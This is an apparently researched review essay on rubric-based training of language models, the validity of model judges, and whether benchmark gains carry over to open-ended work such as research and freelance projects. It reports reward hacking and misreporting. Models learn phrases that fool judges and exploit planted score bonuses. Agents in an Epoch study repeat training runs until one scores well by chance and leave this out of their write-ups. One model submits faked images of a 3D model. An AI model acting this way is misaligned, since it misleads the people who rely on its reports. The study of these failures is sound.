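A stronger judge is the most direct remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for occasional checks.

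Those checks show how late the damage can begin. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for a model with 8 billion weights rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A developer could stop training at the peak but needs a way to recognise it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require another judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

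A short trial run may end before a model starts to exploit flaws in the scoring. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a certain feature. On one set of tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words around training step 116, but did not exploit a bonus for praising its own answer until about step 478. Models tended to exploit a bonus sooner when good answers already had the feature, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature along with the quality of the answer. No exploitation appeared in two of the eight set-ups. Training on health questions with the self-praise bonus lowered a model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4%.

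Yang and colleagues propose randomly leaving out 30–50% of the criteria at each step. The same reduced rubric applies to all attempts at a task, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns a reward on only some steps, while a generally better answer earns one on almost every step. With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-weight model an average score late in training of 57.4% in science, up from 50.4%, and 30.1% in medicine, up from 28.2%.

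The decline was smaller, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks were close, at 67.5% with all criteria kept and 69.8% with some dropped. The method therefore mainly helps developers who train for too long, and stopping at the right step would achieve much the same. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block worked better, but no version of the method can penalise a fault that the full rubric doesn't mention.

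### Adding criteria as new faults appear

Negative criteria can address omissions, but whoever writes them has to predict what a model will do wrong. Rezaei and colleagues instead add criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns important differences into criteria that the rubric lacks.

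In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility earns full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. In their method, a model compares the two answers and uses the differences to add the missing criteria. They prove that the error missing criteria cause in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed, human-written rubrics, but a fault that both the comparing model and the judge overlook still goes unpenalized.

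*DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports and found that a negative criterion reduced an unwanted habit. The model had started to include Python code in its answers, which the fixed rubric did not mention. Rubrics revised during training began to penalise the code, and it became less common.

Revision also helps when criteria become too easy, because a criterion that every attempt meets no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. *RARE* (2026) found that this happened to more and more of the original criteria as training went on. To isolate the effect of a revision, it trained two copies of a model from the same point for 20 steps on the same data, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The copy with the new rubric improved more. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in a rubric before training begins, and a developer can combine this approach with any of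 the later remedies.

### Training with few or no true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model without a rubric or an answer key. They asked a judge one question about each solution, "Is the answer correct?", and based the reward on the probability it assigned to "Yes". The model, Qwen3-4B, judged its own solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as when the reward was based on the real answers.

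With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different judges made the reward steadier but didn't prevent the collapse, because most of the judges gave wrong answers credit when they contained these phrases.

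Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given the true answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it was given 1%. One possible reason that surprisingly few answers were enough is that the reward was the logarithm of the probability, so a confident "no" lowered the reward far more than a confident "yes" could raise it.

However, mathematics problems have true answers to reveal. For medical advice or a slide presentation, the nearest equivalent would be a small set of attempts that experts had carefully marked. Those marks would be less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem, because experts often disagree.

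Developers can also replace some of the judge's verdicts with simple programs. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick out keywords from good example answers and write short programs to check features such as length and formatting. During training, the reward depended on how well an attempt matched the keywords and passed these checks. A model with 7 billion weights trained this way averaged 39.8 on five open-ended tests, compared with 37.2 when the reward came from a model judge applying a rubric. Matching keywords shows only that an answer mentions the right things, so this reward shares the rubrics' bias towards presence. The example answers came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which limits what the trained model could learn from them.

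The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used automatic checks for questions with a fixed answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. In that study, the combination worked better than either method alone.

### Are model judges valid measuring instruments?

Nearly all of this evidence relies on model judges, either to train the models or to show what went wrong. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this is weak evidence, because the human scores often come from vague or inconsistent instructions. For SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5. Three later studies had models judge fluency, one on a scale of 1 to 3, another on scales up to 5 and 100, and the third by direct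 comparison or on a scale up to 10. Only one kept the original definition. A correlation between such scores doesn't establish that they measure the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues also question whether models are capable judges and whether they are as cheap and easy to scale as their users assume.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting model judges, applies the social sciences' standard of validity to them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns validity into a two-part test. A judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and should change after an edit that does. The second part is needed because a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass the first.

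Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones. They were especially bad at noticing added certainty. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for a changed verdict so that the judges would be stable, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the relevant edits. The test covers only one quality, so a judge that fails it might still reliably notice whether an answer mentions a symptom.

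Ordinary tests of judges can miss this weakness. In five public collections, simple rules based only on surface features, such as length and format, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge could therefore agree with many of those labels without assessing the quality they are supposed to record.

Sometimes a judge makes scoring errors because of the question it is given. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of AI agents working in teams. The judge looked for statements that contradicted the facts, so it counted a mistake against an agent that had only reported a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring method, so a better model would not have fixed it.

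The case for model judges is stronger when they apply specific criteria. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with experts at a macro-F1 of about 0.80, which is within the range that physicians reach with each other. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped judges pick the better of two medical answers, and that the smallest judge models benefited most.

Judgements of overall quality are less secure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained on a weighted sum of rubric scores. The judges were not given a rubric. In medicine both preferred the answers from before training, one in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%. In science one preferred them in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. The finding that rubric training made answers worse is therefore much better supported in medicine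 than in science, though neither study asked doctors to compare answers from before and after training.

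## Do results on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

A rubric covers one task, but people who rely on AI usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model that excels at mathematics and programming can also run a research project or advise a business. This is much harder to check than whether a single answer is right.

### Was it right to open a second bakery?

Suppose a bakery owner asks a model whether to open a second shop. She asks about profit, but she also wants to keep her longest-serving baker, avoid a large loan and be home for dinner. She may not realise how much these aims matter to her until a plan conflicts with them, so nobody could write a complete rubric for grading the model's advice beforehand.

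The results arrive late, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. They also have many causes. If the new shop loses $30,000 in its first year, the advice may have been bad, or roadworks may have kept customers away.

She also can't observe what would have happened if she had kept only one shop. Suppose the bakery's profit was $80,000 in the year before the expansion and $90,000 in the year after. If a competitor's closure would have raised the profit of a single shop to $100,000, expanding cost her $10,000, even though her profit rose. Her records include the outcome but not this comparison, whereas hospital records often lack the outcome itself. A large chain could open shops in randomly chosen towns and compare those towns with the rest, but she makes this decision only once.

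Even if the advice was right, that is weak evidence that the answer to her next question will be right. She might ask whether to dismiss a manager or sue a supplier, and no set of test cases covers everything she could ask.

A programmer can much more easily find out whether a patch stops a crash. The aim is explicit, the answer comes within minutes, and the programmer can run the software with and without the patch.

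### What does a test score measure?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. They developed the idea of *construct validity*, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply to benchmarks for language models. It is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Researchers can examine it in several ways, shown here for an imaginary test of business judgement:

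| Kind of validity | Question | What a good test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Do related measures agree? | Models that score well also do well on other tests of business decisions |
| Discriminant | Do unrelated measures differ? | Scores don't simply follow the length of the answers |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later results? | Businesses that take advice from higher-scoring models do better |
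| Content | Do the tasks cover everything important? | The test includes staff and suppliers as well as prices |

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers published up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Only 53.4% of these papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About a third compared their results with another benchmark that measures something similar, the minimum needed to check whether related measures agree. Just 16% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models.

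Most of the benchmarks in the review also used checkable tasks, with 81.3% relying at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer and fewer than 10% using complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a version of kappa averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also ends before most of today's tests of AI agents appeared.

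Even in mathematics, testing a model on a convenient set of questions can give misleading results. Bean and colleagues point out that students take the AIME without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to put numbers on validity. The starting point is a latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden abilities from many test scores. With a single ability, a simplified version is

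s_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

where s_ij is the score of model i on test j, θ_i is the model's hidden ability, λ_j is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and ε_ij is measurement error. The difficulty is that larger language models do better on almost everything, so the "ability" that the method finds tends to be little more than the model's size. Kearns therefore lets size influence ability, so that θ_i = g(size_i) + u_i, where g describes the usual benefit of size and u_i is whatever size doesn't explain.

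Scores on two tasks can be correlated across models even if practice on one task doesn't improve the other. Suppose small models score 20% on both a mathematics test and a letter-writing test, while large models score 80% on both. The two scores are closely related across all models, but among models of the same size, those that are better at mathematics may be no better at writing letters. Giving one of these models extra practice in mathematics might not improve its letters.

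Kearns fitted the combined method to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The method explained the scores more simply than an ordinary latent factor model. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. But those tests were also marked automatically, so the result doesn't show that any of the estimated abilities predict success at work.

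### Which jobs do the benchmarks cover?

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with an official American list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A model judge matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and at least one task in 208 occupations. Coverage is widest in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

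Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. It sells the expert labour that would fill such gaps, so it benefits if they look large. Its estimate of coverage is also lower because it left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved and limited how many it included from each field. The list of occupations includes a lot of physical work, which no test of software agents could cover. Mercor calls the results provisional.

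Coverage does not establish validity either. Five questions about drafting contracts count as coverage of that task whether or not a good score on them predicts a good contract.

### Can agents do research without a fixed answer?

AI research is a useful test because only part of it is checkable. A program can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but nothing specifies which ideas to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October study by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method. The study compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It cut off their internet access and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

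On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method. But its approach, which seemed to copy earlier work, made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the gains that Epoch ruled out, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. If chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models noted the problem in their reasoning, but Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. So even with a numerical target, people had to read the work to decide which gains counted.

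Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training but still didn't match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a known idea. The study covers only one invention, though, and an agent that is poor at rediscovering SDPO could still be good at improving something else.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set no numerical target. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original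 papers then graded the results.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of the money for the model unspent.

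The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because ordinary peer review is erratic. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Some of the faults in the AI's papers don't depend on anyone's taste. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked. An extra run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, but two papers are a very small sample.

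Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Perhaps the lack of a score to raise explains the difference, although the two studies also used different instructions and mostly different models.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on work that somebody has already paid for. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, worth about $144,000 in total. The projects include architectural drawings, animation, audio editing, data analysis and web applications, and took people an average of 29 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good, according to the Center's *A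 Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Date | Best model or agent | Projects done to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 16% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the latest result. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about six percentage points, so chance can't explain the lead or the improvement since July.

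Changes in how the agents were run contributed to the rise, along with better models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that in July the agents began working with a second agent, which inspected their work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but counting the other 22 as failures would still give it a score of 14.6%.

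The evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. This standard is closer to the purpose of the work than passing a set of tests, but the actual clients don't make the judgment, and nobody tracks what happens to a logo or building plan afterwards. The index also excludes conversations with clients and projects that last for months.

In July the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with a model judge. After calibration on older models, the judge put the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which an evaluator discovered only by opening the 3D model. A developer who used such a judge as a grader in training would reward the AI model for faking the images.

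Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met an average of 65% of the criteria in Epoch's rubrics. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them rank highest on Epoch's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks. Predictive validity requires this sort of check, though here, unlike in GDPval, the employer whose work was tested also graded the models.

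### Is the gap getting wider?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the study with Kirgis. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate how well AI performs in messier work.

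By contrast, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, treats SWE-bench as a reliable proxy for general programming ability. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write all their code through AI. The faulty tests and METR's study of maintainers weaken the first argument. The second is stronger, because programmers would be unlikely to rely on AI so much if it were only good at benchmarks. But these programmers still choose what to build and can reject the code the AI writes.

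thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a METR investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If that is right, AI is already very useful in open-ended research even though it can't yet do a whole project alone. But the doubling at Anthropic refers to Epoch's index, so the evidence of faster progress comes largely from the kind of test whose relevance Kapoor and colleagues question. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

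Whether the gap is growing depends partly on how one measures it. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose by 57 percentage points in eight months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance work, rose more slowly, by 39 points in about 13 months. In relative terms, however, the freelance score grew more than sixteenfold and the coding score between three and four times. The rejected papers can't show whether the gap is widening, because a test at one point in time may reveal a gap but not how it changes.

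Some results also fit poorly with the division between checkable and open-ended work. According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents do best at freelance projects such as sound effects, logos and reports, while programming projects often go wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models for users. Such code is much easier to test than a logo. The number of parts that have to work together may matter as much as whether a program can check the result. OpenAI's estimate of the success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

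### Does practice on checkable tasks teach anything more general?

None of these scores measures only what a model learned from checkable tasks. Developers now also train models with rubrics and in simulated offices, so a model could score better on freelance work because it was trained on similar work. Experiments that changed one part of the training or research process provide more direct evidence.

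Some transfer is plausible because finding a bug and planning an experiment both require a model to keep track of what it has tried and notice when a result makes no sense. The engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues is consistent with this. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past almost all of their errors. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that stronger models were better at running experiments and also at choosing them and interpreting noisy results. But its task had a fixed score, and none of the agents produced a fundamentally new method.

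Experiments that train models with rubrics give mixed evidence. Gunjal and colleagues found that a better reward for written answers also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, so some ability does transfer between the two formats. But the dispute is about transfer in the opposite direction, from checkable tasks to open-ended work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training that raised a model's score on detailed medical criteria more than halved its score on physicians' broader criteria. If a gain can disappear when similar answers are scored differently, there is little reason to assume that it will carry over to a different profession. However, a model judge supplied the reward in that experiment, and training with a sound automatic check might not have the same effect.

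*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a related Anthropic experiment on research methods. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The score measured how far training moved the strong model from the weak teacher's performance (0) to its own full ability (1). If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a result of 70% scores 0.5.

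The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two people scored 0.23 after seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 after five more days. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than those in the experiment, the improvement was half a point and could have been due to chance. Anthropic tried only one simple way of evaluating Sonnet 4, and observes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of their models and data. The experiment tested whether a discovery carries over, rather than a trained skill, but reinforcement learning has a similar risk because it also searches for whatever raises a fixed score.

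An informal test shows how hard it can be to recognise a good answer in open-ended work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan may well be good, but nobody will know for a year whether it earns the $20,000.

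If transfer is weak, developers can still train directly on open-ended work, provided they have a grader they can trust. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that more targeted training might overcome agents' lack of creativity and judgement, and treats how quickly it does so as something to measure. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.
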